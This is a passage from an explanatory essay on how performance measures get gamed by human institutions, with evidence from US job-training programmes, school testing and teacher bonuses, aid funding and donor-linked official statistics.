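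The National JTPA Study made it possible to check this by holding a lottery at 16 centres among people whom staff had accepted. The winners could use JTPA services, while centres turned the others away for 18 months. The two groups were alike at the start, so later differences in earnings or employment showed the programme's impact. Researchers surveyed people about 18 months after the lottery and a smaller random sample again at about 30 months. The experiment found benefits for adults. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003) gives the average gain over 30 months as $1,837 for women and $1,599 for men.

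In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used this experiment to examine the performance measures. They could not compare each trainee's score with the impact on that trainee, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without training. Instead, they divided the adults of each sex into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics recorded before the lottery, such as race, age, schooling, marital status, time since last job, welfare receipt and training centre.

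For each subgroup, the researchers calculated the average score on a performance measure and the impact from the experiment. They corrected the impacts for lottery winners who never enrolled, 41% of the men and 37% of the women. For example, if winners in a subgroup earned $600 more on average than losers, and 60% of the winners had enrolled, the impact per trainee was $1,000. They then fitted a line across the subgroups to see whether those with higher scores also had larger impacts.

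Outcomes measured at termination often did not predict the programme's effect on earnings. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage at termination was associated with an 18-month earnings impact $577.61 lower. With a standard error of $304, this result fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Wage differences accounted for 8% of the variation in impact between subgroups (R² = 0.08).

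This was one of 32 comparisons, covering four performance measures, two outcomes, two follow-up periods and both sexes. For women, 15 of the 16 relationships were negative. For men, most were positive. Three of the men's results, all based on employment rather than wages, were positive and significant at the 10% level, and they are the only evidence in the study that the measures worked as intended. A fourth employment result for men was negative and significant at the same level. In all, seven of the 32 comparisons were significant at the 10% level, four of them negative, while chance alone would produce about three. No measure accounted for more than about 12% of the variation in impact.

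The results are therefore better evidence that the measures contained almost no information about impact than that they were negatively related to it. An award based on such a measure is close to random. Scores taken at 13 weeks were usually more weakly related to impact than scores taken at termination, which weakens the case for the 1990 reform.

One reason may be that good training leads some people to study further. Someone who leaves a JTPA course and enrols at a college counts as a failure under the performance measures, because their earnings will be low after 13 weeks, though perhaps much higher five years later.

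One reason for caution is that the 16 centres had volunteered, after an attempt to choose centres at random failed because so many refused. On average, though, the 16 looked much like the rest. The estimates for individual subgroups were also imprecise. When Heckman and colleagues compared impacts between people with different work records, schooling or welfare status, they could rule out equal impacts in only five of 32 tests. If training had about the same effect on everyone, no measure could have predicted who would gain most.

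Heckman and colleagues found six other studies that compared short-run measures with impacts in American employment programmes. Four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. One of the four examined Job Corps, a training programme for young people, and found no systematic difference in impact between centres that ranked in the top third for three years running and those that ranked in the bottom third. Another drew on the same JTPA experiment, so it adds less evidence than a separate trial would.

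The most favourable of the six concerned a programme that trained women on welfare as home health aides. Trainees with better employment and earnings after the programme also tended to have larger earnings gains from it. But the trainees all had similar backgrounds and took the same course, and few would have gone on to further study. Short-run measures may work reasonably well in a programme this narrow.

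### How much cream skimming cost

If short-run scores are unrelated to impact, choosing people with high scores should do little to reduce the programme's total benefit. Heckman and colleagues also reached that conclusion in a second way. They assumed that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings, so that someone who would have been the median earner without it is also the median earner with it. They could then compare earnings with and without training at each point in the distribution.

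The bottom fifth of women in both groups earned nothing over the 18 months, so the estimated impact for them was zero. From there up to the 90th percentile, the impact was steady at around $800, and it was higher in the top tenth. Choosing a woman near the 70th percentile over one near the 30th therefore made almost no difference to the total benefit. Giving places only to the bottom fifth would have produced no estimated gain in earnings. The pattern for men was similar but estimated less precisely.

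The assumption about order is strong, and some of the subgroup results conflict. Over 30 months, women on welfare gained an estimated $3,624 from training, while women not on welfare lost $947. Since women on welfare tended to score badly, this suggests that cream skimming did some harm. Among men, those who already had a job gained most over 18 months, so cream skimming may have helped slightly. Heckman and colleagues judge that cream skimming reduced efficiency little, if at all, and that its opponents have to rely on arguments about fairness.

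The performance standards may still have done harm, because centres could also change the kind of training they gave. Heckman and colleagues illustrate this with two invented groups, A and B. Classroom training would raise group A's earnings by 100 but its performance score by only 20, while help with job search would raise both by 40. For group B, job search help is better on both measures, and also raises each by 40. Staff would give A classroom training and B job search help if there were no standards, but the standards lead them to give both groups job search help, so A's earnings rise by 60 less. Researchers who collect data afterwards see the same score and the same impact for both groups, and no sign that A used to gain more. The experiment took place when the standards were already in force, so it could have missed losses of this kind.

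The design could also have missed benefits. If the standards made staff work harder and so raised every trainee's earnings by $100, the impact would be $100 higher in every subgroup, and the slope of the line relating scores to impacts would stay the same. The design therefore cannot show whether the standards raised total effort. When they wrote, Heckman and colleagues knew of only one study of that question in a comparable programme. It examined a British government agency and found that incentives raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

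### Full payment by results in the Netherlands

JTPA awards were small compared with a centre's regular budget. The Dutch authorities, who hired private companies to find work for unemployed and disabled people, introduced a much stronger incentive. Between 2002 and 2005, they gradually moved from paying part of the fee by results to paying all of it that way. *Cream-Skimming, Parking and Other Intended and Unintended Effects of High-Powered, Performance-Based Contracts* (Koning and Heinrich, 2013) uses this gradual change to compare clients under the old and new contracts.

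Full payment by results increased job placements for the more employable clients, though their jobs did not last longer, and it did little for those who were hardest to place. The researchers also found that the companies engaged in cream skimming (choosing clients who were easier to place) and other gaming, but this had little effect on placement rates. The extra placements therefore seem to have come mainly from what the companies did for clients rather than from which clients they chose.

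### New measures under later laws

Congress replaced JTPA with the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA), which took effect in 2000. Several of its performance measures addressed known weaknesses. The main employment rate left out people who already had a job when they registered, so centres could no longer count them as successes. Measurement continued until about six months after people left, and states had to use wage records from unemployment insurance. Two surveys measured how satisfied trainees and employers were.

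WIA also compared trainees' earnings before and after the programme, which should make applicants with high earnings less attractive. This is closer to measuring impact, but it can overstate it, because people often sign up for training soon after losing a job or having their hours cut, when their earnings are unusually low. Many would have recovered without help, and a before-and-after measure counts that recovery as an effect of the programme.

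Under WIA, states negotiated their targets with the Department of Labor, whereas JTPA had used a formula. Programmes still selected clients with their targets in mind. Heckman and colleagues' book cites a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, which concluded that the need to meet performance levels might be "the driving factor in deciding who receives WIA-funded services".

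Courty and Marschke see this history as trial and error. Officials introduce a measure, local managers learn how to raise it, and officials then revise it. Managers know far more than officials about how to influence the numbers, so Courty and Marschke doubt that anyone can identify a good measure before trying it out. The revisions look like responses to known problems, but they came slowly, with eight years before the first major one and another ten before the second. Courty and Marschke later turned their work on JTPA into a general test for distortion.

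Under the current law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, the main measures include employment in the second and fourth quarters after people leave a programme, and median earnings in the second quarter, without a comparison to what they earned before. These dates are later than under JTPA, but the main measures are still outcomes, so programmes still have a reason to prefer applicants who would do well anyway.

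The newest large experiment tested programmes under WIA, the previous law, for adults and for workers who had lost their jobs. Sheena McConnell and colleagues reported results 15 months after random assignment, with 30-month results to follow, according to the Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank critical of federal job training. The data could support the kind of comparison that Heckman and colleagues made for JTPA, but a published one is hard to find.

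## Schools: teaching what the test asks

JTPA centres could raise their scores by choosing whom to train. Most state schools have to take the children who live nearby, so a school under pressure to raise test scores is more likely to change what it teaches.

A test can cover only a sample of a subject. A year of arithmetic might include 200 skills, such as adding fractions or reading a timetable, and the exam might test 40 of them. If a child gets half the questions right, parents and teachers assume the child has mastered about half the course. That is reasonable unless somebody has prepared the child for those 40 in particular. The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, argues that state tests make such preparation easy because they cover the same narrow part of the curriculum every year, too often the part that is easiest to assess.

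Suppose a child has mastered 100 of the 200 skills in the arithmetic course, including 20 of the 40 on the test. The teacher works out from old papers which 40 come up, and spends the spring on the 20 that the child lacks. The child's score rises from 50% to 100%, but the child now knows only 120 of the 200 skills, or 60% of the course. The test score has risen by 50 percentage points and mastery of the course by only 10. This is *score inflation*, a rise in a score that is larger than the rise in what it is meant to measure.

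Teaching can shift toward a test in three ways. A school can move hours from untested subjects such as history to tested ones such as arithmetic. An arithmetic teacher can drop topics that rarely come up in the exam. The teacher can also coach children in the question format, for example by showing them how to rule out wrong answers on a multiple-choice paper.

When a school takes hours from history to teach arithmetic, the children learn more arithmetic, so the higher arithmetic score is not inflated. They also learn less history, but nobody tests that. Coaching and dropping topics inflate the score because they raise it without an equal improvement in arithmetic as a whole. A little coaching may be harmless or useful, since a child who has never seen a multiple-choice paper may score below what they know. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains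 Under High-Stakes Conditions*, classified forms of test preparation by their likely effect on whether a gain can be trusted. They argued that the traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging gains made under high stakes.

### Payment by results in Victorian England

England's Revised Code of 1862 tied school funding to exam results. A government inspector visited each school once a year and examined the children in reading, writing and arithmetic. A child who had attended regularly could earn the school eight shillings, and the school lost a third of that for each subject the child failed.

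Under the Revised Code, history and geography earned schools no grants, and many schools neglected them. In 1867 the government began adding grants for further subjects. Teaching suffered in the tested subjects too. Inspectors examined reading from a set book, and some children learned the book by heart. The poet Matthew Arnold, who worked as a school inspector, complained that schools were getting children who could not really read through the reading exam. Arnold had opposed the Code from the start, and inspectors had no second test to check his impression against. The government abandoned the system in the 1890s.

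### Texarkana and the federal experiment

In 1969 the school system in Texarkana, Arkansas, hired a private firm to teach children at risk of dropping out. According to GAO's *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, the firm's payment depended on raising achievement by more than a guaranteed minimum of one school grade, roughly what an average pupil learns in a year. Early reports in 1970 were good. Then an outside evaluator discovered that the firm had been teaching children the answers to questions on the final test.

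The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test, which they had done. Campbell reports that most people considered this scandalous, though they were still arguing in 1976 over whether a contractor could tutor children on similar questions from other tests. The contractors' defence shows how a proxy can become a contract's goal, since the payment terms rewarded higher test scores but did not require that the children could read.

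The good early reports had helped persuade the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the federal anti-poverty agency, to run a much larger trial. It took place in the 1970–71 school year and cost about $6 million. Six firms taught reading and mathematics in 18 school districts to poor children who were well behind in those subjects. About 27,000 children in grades 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 took part, including those in comparison groups.

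Up to three quarters of each firm's payment depended on standardised tests at the beginning and end of the year, and the rest on five shorter tests in between. One firm guaranteed that its older pupils would advance by 1.5 grade levels. It earned nothing for a child who gained 1.4, $82.50 for one who gained 1.5, and $15 for every further tenth of a grade. A firm paid this way had little reason to spend time on a child who was unlikely to reach the minimum.

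Most children fell far short of such targets. The OEO reported these average gains, in grade levels. It gave none for grade 1, where the first test measured readiness for school.

| Grade | Reading, taught by firms | Reading, ordinary schools | Mathematics, taught by firms | Mathematics, ordinary schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
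| 8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The OEO concluded that the firms had done no better than ordinary schools. A contractor had checked the firms' materials for anything too close to the test questions, so coaching may have produced the success in Texarkana, and the gains may have disappeared because the materials were now being checked.

The experiment was too flawed to establish that. The OEO gave the firms the weakest schools in each district instead of choosing schools at random. Children in ordinary schools had higher starting scores in 119 of 212 comparisons, and the firms' pupils did in only 18. Children who start ahead tend to learn faster, so this gap biased the results against the firms. Nobody monitored the ordinary schools, so teachers there could have coached pupils for the test. Some lessons in the ordinary schools were also twice as long as the firms'.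 GAO judged that the question of whether performance contracts worked "remains unanswered".

On the main tests, the firms earned an average of 33% of the maximum. The OEO then increased the payments, mostly by adding about $845,000 for lost teaching time. Three firms had settled their accounts by March 1973, and according to GAO their final payments had little or no relationship to what their pupils had learned.

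Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, counted nearly 100 school districts that had used such contracts. Their use has revived since the Covid pandemic, especially for tutoring and educational software. FutureEd reports that Michigan now requires schools to use them to get money from a $50 million fund for online tutoring.

The consultancy WestEd recently published the first independent evaluation of the new contracts, covering eight districts. According to the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Proof Points* (2026), WestEd found gains in three of the four programmes it analysed rigorously. WestEd could not tell whether the gains came from the contracts or from the coaching the Center gave the districts. The Center promotes these contracts, so it has an interest in the result.

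### Kentucky and Texas

An outside evaluator caught the Texarkana firm because it had taught specific answers. Score inflation is harder to see when thousands of teachers each shift their teaching slightly toward the test. Researchers can look for it with an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same goal that carries no stakes. In the United States, they can use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils in each state. Schools do not receive their own NAEP scores, and each child answers only some of the questions, so teachers have little reason to prepare children for it.

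To compare gains on two tests, researchers divide the change in each test's average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. The result is called an *effect size*. For scale, smaller classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s. Teachers at schools that improved enough could share millions of dollars in bonuses, while failing schools could face outside intervention (Education Week, 1998). Scores rose quickly. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, a RAND study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether the gains represented real learning or inflation. It found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's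 NAEP scores did not rise. In mathematics, NAEP scores rose only about a quarter as much as scores on the state test.

Kentucky's NAEP reading score did improve later, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. But the share of children excluded from the assessment also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%, as Wise notes in an analysis for the federal government. Excluding more children with disabilities could by itself raise the average. Researchers checked this using the excluded children's results on the state's own test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first announced (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*). Kentucky's children had therefore probably become better readers, even if their state test scores had overstated the improvement.

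Texas attracted more attention because its gains were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how the state evaluated teachers and principals. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared results on the TAAS and NAEP over four-year periods.

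Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. They rose by only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour on NAEP, about the same as in the rest of the country. Texas clearly beat the national trend on NAEP only in fourth-grade mathematics, where scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, and even there the gains on the TAAS were larger.

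The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and black pupils. The gap shrank substantially on the TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about twice as large on NAEP as on the TAAS. A ceiling effect may explain part of the difference. If the TAAS was too easy for the best pupils, their scores had no room to rise and other pupils would appear to catch up. But a ceiling would also have held down the overall gain on the TAAS, which makes it harder to explain why that gain was larger than the one on NAEP.

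Klein and colleagues thought it plausible that schools were spending a great deal of time preparing for the TAAS. The state published the questions each year, and the next year's test looked much the same. The researchers did not establish that this preparation caused the difference between TAAS and NAEP gains, and the two tests may have covered somewhat different skills. Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP, but that should lower scores about equally every year and so leave the gains unchanged.

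Klein and colleagues also gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools three other tests a few weeks after the TAAS. Children who did well in mathematics on the TAAS tended to do well in mathematics on another test, with a correlation of 0.46, but the correlation between schools' averages on the two tests was only 0.02. Among the three other tests, the correlations between school averages ran from 0.71 to 0.88. A school's TAAS average was therefore almost no help in predicting how well its pupils would do on the other tests. This could happen if schools differed greatly in how much they coached, but Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of Texas, which could be unusual.

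*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the usual explanation for inflated test scores. Its title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average, and to a 1980s finding that nearly every American state reported above-average scores. It blames the inflation on lax test security and argues that it occurs whether or not a test has stakes. The Texas comparison cannot rule out lax security, because teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils, while trained administrators from outside the classroom gave NAEP. A better comparison would keep the exam and its security the same and change only the stakes.

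### Chicago: effort and the passing mark

In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils in certain grades if they scored too low, and putting schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached national norms. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) compared later scores with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. Reading and mathematics scores rose sharply. But younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that had no such consequences.

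Jacob then looked at individual questions, and the pattern of right answers suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder. Effort complicates the idea of inflation. A pupil who used to give up halfway through and now finishes the paper scores higher without knowing more. The new score may be more accurate, because the earlier one understated what the pupil knew, but the rise is not evidence of learning.

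Besides changing their lessons, Chicago's teachers placed more pupils in special education, pre-emptively made some repeat a grade, and moved teaching time away from science and social studies.

The form of the target also affected which pupils gained. Suppose the passing mark is 60 and three pupils would score 30, 57 and 85 without extra help. A term of help might add 8 points to any of their scores, but it would raise the school's pass rate only if it went to the pupil on 57. In *Left Behind by Design*, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) looked for this pattern in Chicago after the 1996 reforms and again after No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that judged schools by how many pupils passed.

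Both times, pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably in reading and mathematics. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The JTPA centres practised cream skimming when admitting people, whereas these schools kept every pupil but appear to have given some more attention than others. Other schemes could avoid this by giving the school the same reward for a given gain, such as 8 points, whichever pupil made it.

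### Two trials of teacher bonuses

The American studies compare tests, cities or years that may have differed in more than the stakes. Two randomised trials of teacher bonuses provide stronger evidence.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya that the education ministry considered particularly in need of help. For two years from 1998, a Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers of grades 4 to 8 in 50 of these schools, chosen at random. Schools competed on their average score in the district's exams or on how much it had improved. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. Each year, 24 of the 50 schools could win.

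The charity wanted to discourage dropping out, so it counted every pupil enrolled at the start. A child who missed a multiple-choice exam got a score of 15, when random guessing would probably have earned 25. Teachers could raise their school's average just by getting enrolled children to turn up. More children sat the exams, which accounted for two thirds of the schools' gain on the prize formula, but the dropout rate did not change.

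Scores on the district exams also rose. But the charity gave all 100 schools separate exams unconnected to the prizes, and on those the differences were small and not statistically significant. Pupils in the prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests that they had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

Teachers in the prize schools were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time. Their pupils reported no increase in homework, though three quarters of the teachers claimed to have set more. The number of extra sessions to prepare for the exams did increase. After the prizes ended, the gain on the formula disappeared.

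Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011) reported a more positive result from Andhra Pradesh in India. It compared 100 government primary schools without bonuses to 200 where teachers received cash bonuses based on improvement in pupils' mathematics and language scores. In half of the 200, the bonus depended on each teacher's own pupils, and in the other half on the whole school.

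| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with and without rewards | 50 and 50 | 200 and 100 |
| Typical reward | Prize worth 21–43% of a month's pay, for winning schools | Cash averaging about 3% of a year's pay |
| Rewarded exams after two years | Higher scores, and more pupils taking the exams | Mathematics up 0.27 standard deviations, language up 0.17 |
| Exams without rewards | Small gains, not statistically significant | Science up 0.11, social studies up 0.18 |
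| Teachers' attendance | No change | No change |

The Indian and Kenyan rewards were similar in size, so size does not explain the difference. A bonus of 3% of a year's pay is about 36% of a month's, well within the Kenyan range. The Indian bonuses gave more teachers something to gain, since teachers did not have to beat another school to earn one. But the Kenyan teachers responded to their prizes too, so this does not explain why their response helped their pupils so little.

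The exams may explain more. The Kenyan district exams were almost all multiple choice, and local teachers already ran sessions to prepare for them. The Indian researchers designed their own tests, with some questions in the familiar textbook form and others that required pupils to apply an idea in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds. Coaching is less useful when teachers cannot predict the questions, so teaching the subject may have been the quickest way to raise scores in India.

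Teachers could also easily raise their average under the Kenyan formula by getting more enrolled children to take the exam, which left them with less need to improve their lessons.

A third possibility is that the rewarded and unrewarded work in India reinforced each other. A child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook, so a bonus for language may improve science even if the teacher spends no extra time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this, and the effect is plausible in primary schools, where many children are only beginning to read.

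The contrast is weaker than it looks because the trials tested for wider benefits in different ways. The Kenyan trial used separate exams to check whether the gains were real. The Indian trial used different subjects, and pupils could have done better in science just because they had become better at taking tests. The results on unfamiliar questions are evidence against this explanation but do not rule it out. The Kenyan trial was also smaller, and its estimates are consistent with a modest improvement in what children knew.

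The Kenyan experiment helps with the argument over test security because both groups of schools sat the same district exams, and a random draw decided which group could win prizes. The prizes, not a difference in the exam, therefore changed how teachers behaved, though looser security could still have made matters worse.

### State tests since 2009

State tests and NAEP continued to disagree after the 1990s. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared their trends in reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. It used 628 pairs of two-year changes from 2009 to 2024, excluding 2019 to 2022, when the pandemic disrupted schools.

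A state that lowers the passing mark on its test will report more passes even if children have learned nothing extra, so reardon and colleagues first limited their data to periods in which the test and its standards stayed comparable. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests, only 17% of the state trends they wanted to use were comparable. Between 2022 and 2024, the figure was 76%.

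On average, state scores improved by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. A gain of that size would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Over ten years, the difference would add up to 0.25, as much as the smaller classes raised scores in Tennessee, though few states keep the same test that long. Two earlier studies, one of four states in the 1990s and one of 26 states between 2003 and 2005, found a difference of 0.08. The difference may have shrunk since then, but the studies used different methods and covered different states.

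In the latest period, from 2022 to 2024, average scores on comparable state tests rose by 0.05 standard deviations, while NAEP scores in the same states, grades and subjects stayed flat. Someone who looked only at the state results would have concluded that schools were recovering from the pandemic. But state scores do not always outpace NAEP scores. The two rose equally between 2011 and 2013, and state scores fell slightly further than NAEP scores between 2019 and 2022.

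reardon and colleagues do not say how much of the gap is inflation. State tests follow each state's own curriculum, so children may have made real progress on material that NAEP does not cover. The state results also still contain useful information. States that gained more on their own tests tended to gain more on NAEP, with an estimated correlation of 0.61 in the years since 2015 and perhaps as high as 0.87 if the state figures contain more random error than the main estimate assumes. Because NAEP samples relatively few children in each state, its own two-year changes are noisy. After correcting for the average gap and discounting the part of each state's change that NAEP usually does not share, reardon and colleagues could estimate a state's true NAEP trend more accurately from its own test than from the published NAEP scores.

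## Funding: how countable programmes are selected

Job centres and schools drifted because their staff changed what they did. A funder's spending can drift even if no programme changes. If programmes that can show numbers win renewal more often than those that cannot, they receive a growing share of the money. Auditing each programme separately would not reveal this shift.

Suppose the council that pays for the tutoring splits its budget equally between charities that tutor children and report their sessions, and charities that help schools teach reading better, which may take years to show up in any figure. A pound does the same good in either kind of programme. At the end of each grant, the council renews 90% of the tutoring money but only 60% of the school-support money, because councillors find a programme with figures easier to defend. It then divides the money it did not renew between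 the two kinds in proportion to what each still holds.

After one round, tutoring keeps £90 for every £60 that school support keeps, or 60% of the budget. Each further round multiplies this ratio by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so after five rounds it is 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, and tutoring has 88% of the money. The table compares tutoring's share under this rule with its share under two milder ones.

| Rounds | 90% and 60% renewed | 90% and 80% renewed | 90% and 60% renewed, freed money split equally |
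|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 53% | 58% |
| 3 | 77% | 59% | 67% |
| 5 | 88% | 64% | 73% |
| 10 | 98% | 76% | 78% |

A small difference in renewal rates has the same effect, but more slowly. If the council splits the freed money equally, tutoring's share never rises above 80%, because school support keeps receiving new grants to replace the ones it loses.

The total good has not changed so far, since a pound does equal good in either kind of programme. The five rounds would reduce the total by about a quarter if school support did twice as much good per pound as tutoring, and increase it by about a quarter if the reverse were true. The council would see the same renewal rates and the same rise in tutoring's share in both cases.

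### American aid and the growth of health programmes

Andrew Natsios (2010), in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, argued that American foreign aid had shifted toward countable programmes. He had run USAID, the US aid agency that the government closed in 2025, and he blamed the auditors, budget officials and congressional committees that oversaw it. They wanted quick results in numbers, which USAID could supply when it handed out food or vaccinated children. It rarely could when it trained a health ministry to run its own vaccinations, or spent years persuading a government to change its laws. Natsios thought this slower work mattered more, because he believed the purpose of aid was to leave behind institutions that function without it.

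Health programmes received about 6% of the American aid budget in 1995 and nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. In the 1980s USAID granted 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships to officials and others from developing countries. By 2010 it granted fewer than 1,000 a year, although its officers rated scholarships as its most successful work.

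USAID also scrutinised some kinds of programme more closely than others. Herbert Beckington, its inspector general from 1977 to 1994, aggressively audited long-term development projects for missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork. Natsios then ran emergency relief, much of it in civil wars where money was hard to trace. He expected the same treatment but never got it, and he thought this was because relief was fast, popular and easy to measure.

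Natsios was defending his agency's staff, and budget shares cannot show why money moved. He also gives political reasons for the shift. No lobby in donor countries opposes health aid, whereas farm lobbies and environmental groups oppose some agricultural aid, and governance programmes threaten powerful people in recipient countries. The rise in health spending also includes the start of PEPFAR, the large American HIV programme, which responded to an epidemic that was killing millions.

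Some of the work he describes could be measured, but only after several years. When USAID planned a network of clinics in Afghanistan in 2001, its health staff warned him that results would take six or seven years. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26%. A study of USAID's democracy programmes between 1985 and 2005 found that countries that received more of this funding became more democratic, with part of the effect appearing several years later. A funder that judged either programme after two years would have seen little reason to renew it.

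Programmes that are slow to show results can also disappoint. From 1982 to 2002 USAID provided more than 90% of the budget of a research centre run by the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto. Natsios credits de Soto with changing how the world thinks about poor people's property rights, but concedes that later field evaluations did not find all the effects de Soto had predicted.

### Tight and loose control of aid projects

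*When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2018) examines what happens to projects when politicians press an aid agency for results. Honig collected success ratings for more than 9,000 projects carried out by nine agencies in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013, and converted them to a six-point scale. He also used international surveys of aid practice to give each agency an autonomy score between 0 and 1. Agencies scored high if they were politically secure and willing to give up control from headquarters. USAID ranked 30th of the 33 agencies with scores, at 0.36, while Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) ranked second, at 0.80.

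Most of the ratings came from the agencies themselves, and a 4 from one agency need not mean the same as a 4 from another. Honig therefore compared each agency's projects only with its other projects. In simplified form, his equation was

success = β₁ × unpredictability + β₂ × (unpredictability × autonomy) + a constant for each agency + controls.

He measured unpredictability with a yearly index of how fragile each country's government and society were. For an agency with no autonomy, β₁ shows how ratings change as a country becomes less predictable. β₂ shows how far autonomy reduces that change.

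Every agency tended to do worse in less predictable countries, but the ratings of tightly controlled agencies dropped much more. The least autonomous agency's predicted rating was over half a point lower in a country about as fragile as Nigeria than in one about as stable as Armenia, while the most autonomous agency's was about 0.06 points lower. The pattern remained when Honig compared projects within the same sector or the same country, and when he controlled for who had rated them.

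His explanation is that field staff know things headquarters cannot check. For example, if a youth minister who backs a training project is about to lose his job, a field officer who hears early can bring career civil servants into the project so that it survives his departure. An officer who must justify each step with hard evidence cannot easily act on a rumour, so he has little reason to listen for one. Tight control may work better where a fixed procedure gives the best results and conditions rarely change. It also limits corruption and favouritism.

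Honig's interviews in South Africa suggest how reporting can shape a project. In the mid-2000s USAID and DFID both tried to improve how local councils there were run. USAID's contractors held training sessions and counted attendance, which someone involved called counting "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in the councils for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. People who worked on the USAID project told Honig that the training had achieved little. DFID's project did better, though he does not call it an overwhelming success. Reporting may not explain the whole difference, because advisers who stay for years are also a different service from a day's training, and probably a more expensive one.

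The larger comparison covers only nine agencies, so something else that the autonomous ones have in common could explain part of the result. The autonomy score also combines several features of an agency, so it cannot isolate the effect of reporting.

Honig also used his data to check whether tightly controlled agencies were avoiding places where good results are hard to get. If they were, they should have completed relatively few projects in unpredictable countries, but he found no such pattern. However, agencies often have little freedom to leave a country, and one that stayed in Nigeria, for example, could still have moved its money from courts to clinics.

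Governments that receive aid also influence which programmes are selected. *Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (Buch, Buntaine and Parks, 2015) argues that countries dependent on aid have strong incentives to impress donors by meeting observable targets, which they can do without any real reform of their institutions.

### When money depends on official figures

A funder that rewards good numbers needs those numbers to be accurate. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared African governments' official statistics with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families directly. In both education and health, the official figures diverged from the survey results once funding depended on the official figures.

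In education, the change came when governments abolished primary school fees and began paying schools a grant for each pupil, so a school could get more money by reporting more pupils. Across 46 surveys in 21 countries, official enrolment exceeded survey enrolment by 2.4 percentage points before fees were abolished, and the gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. In Tanzania, almost every child was in primary school according to official figures, but surveys found that one in six children aged 7 to 13 was not enrolled. The Center for Global Development also notes that official records count registration, while surveys often count attendance. Free schooling may have attracted more children who registered and then seldom came, so the widening gap need not all be false reporting.

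In 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began paying governments a fixed sum for each additional child they reported had received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). According to IHME, a health research institute in Seattle, official figures showed worldwide DTP3 coverage rising from 81% to 90% after Gavi's launch, while survey-based estimates rose only from 69% to 74%. The official figures were already too high before the payments began, and the gap grew from about 12 points to 16. The Center for Global Development reports an estimate that Gavi may have paid $140 million more than the survey figures justified.

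Sandefur and Glassman used measles vaccination as a comparison because Gavi's payments did not reward it. Over-reporting of DTP3 increased after the payments began, but over-reporting of measles vaccination did not. This suggests that the payments caused the increase, rather than a general decline in record-keeping. But when researchers compared official figures with 71 more recent surveys, they found that governments overstated DTP3 coverage by about as much as coverage of four other vaccines. The findings could both be right, since the first is about how over-reporting changed after 2000 and the second is about how large it was years later. But if the payments had a lasting effect, governments should still have been overstating DTP3 coverage by more than coverage of the other vaccines.

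Gavi did check some of the reports. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* describes audits that Gavi commissioned between 2001 and 2005. In 20 of 47 countries, auditors could not find clinic records for at least a fifth of the reported doses. Some of these doses may have been deliberately invented and others accidentally counted twice.

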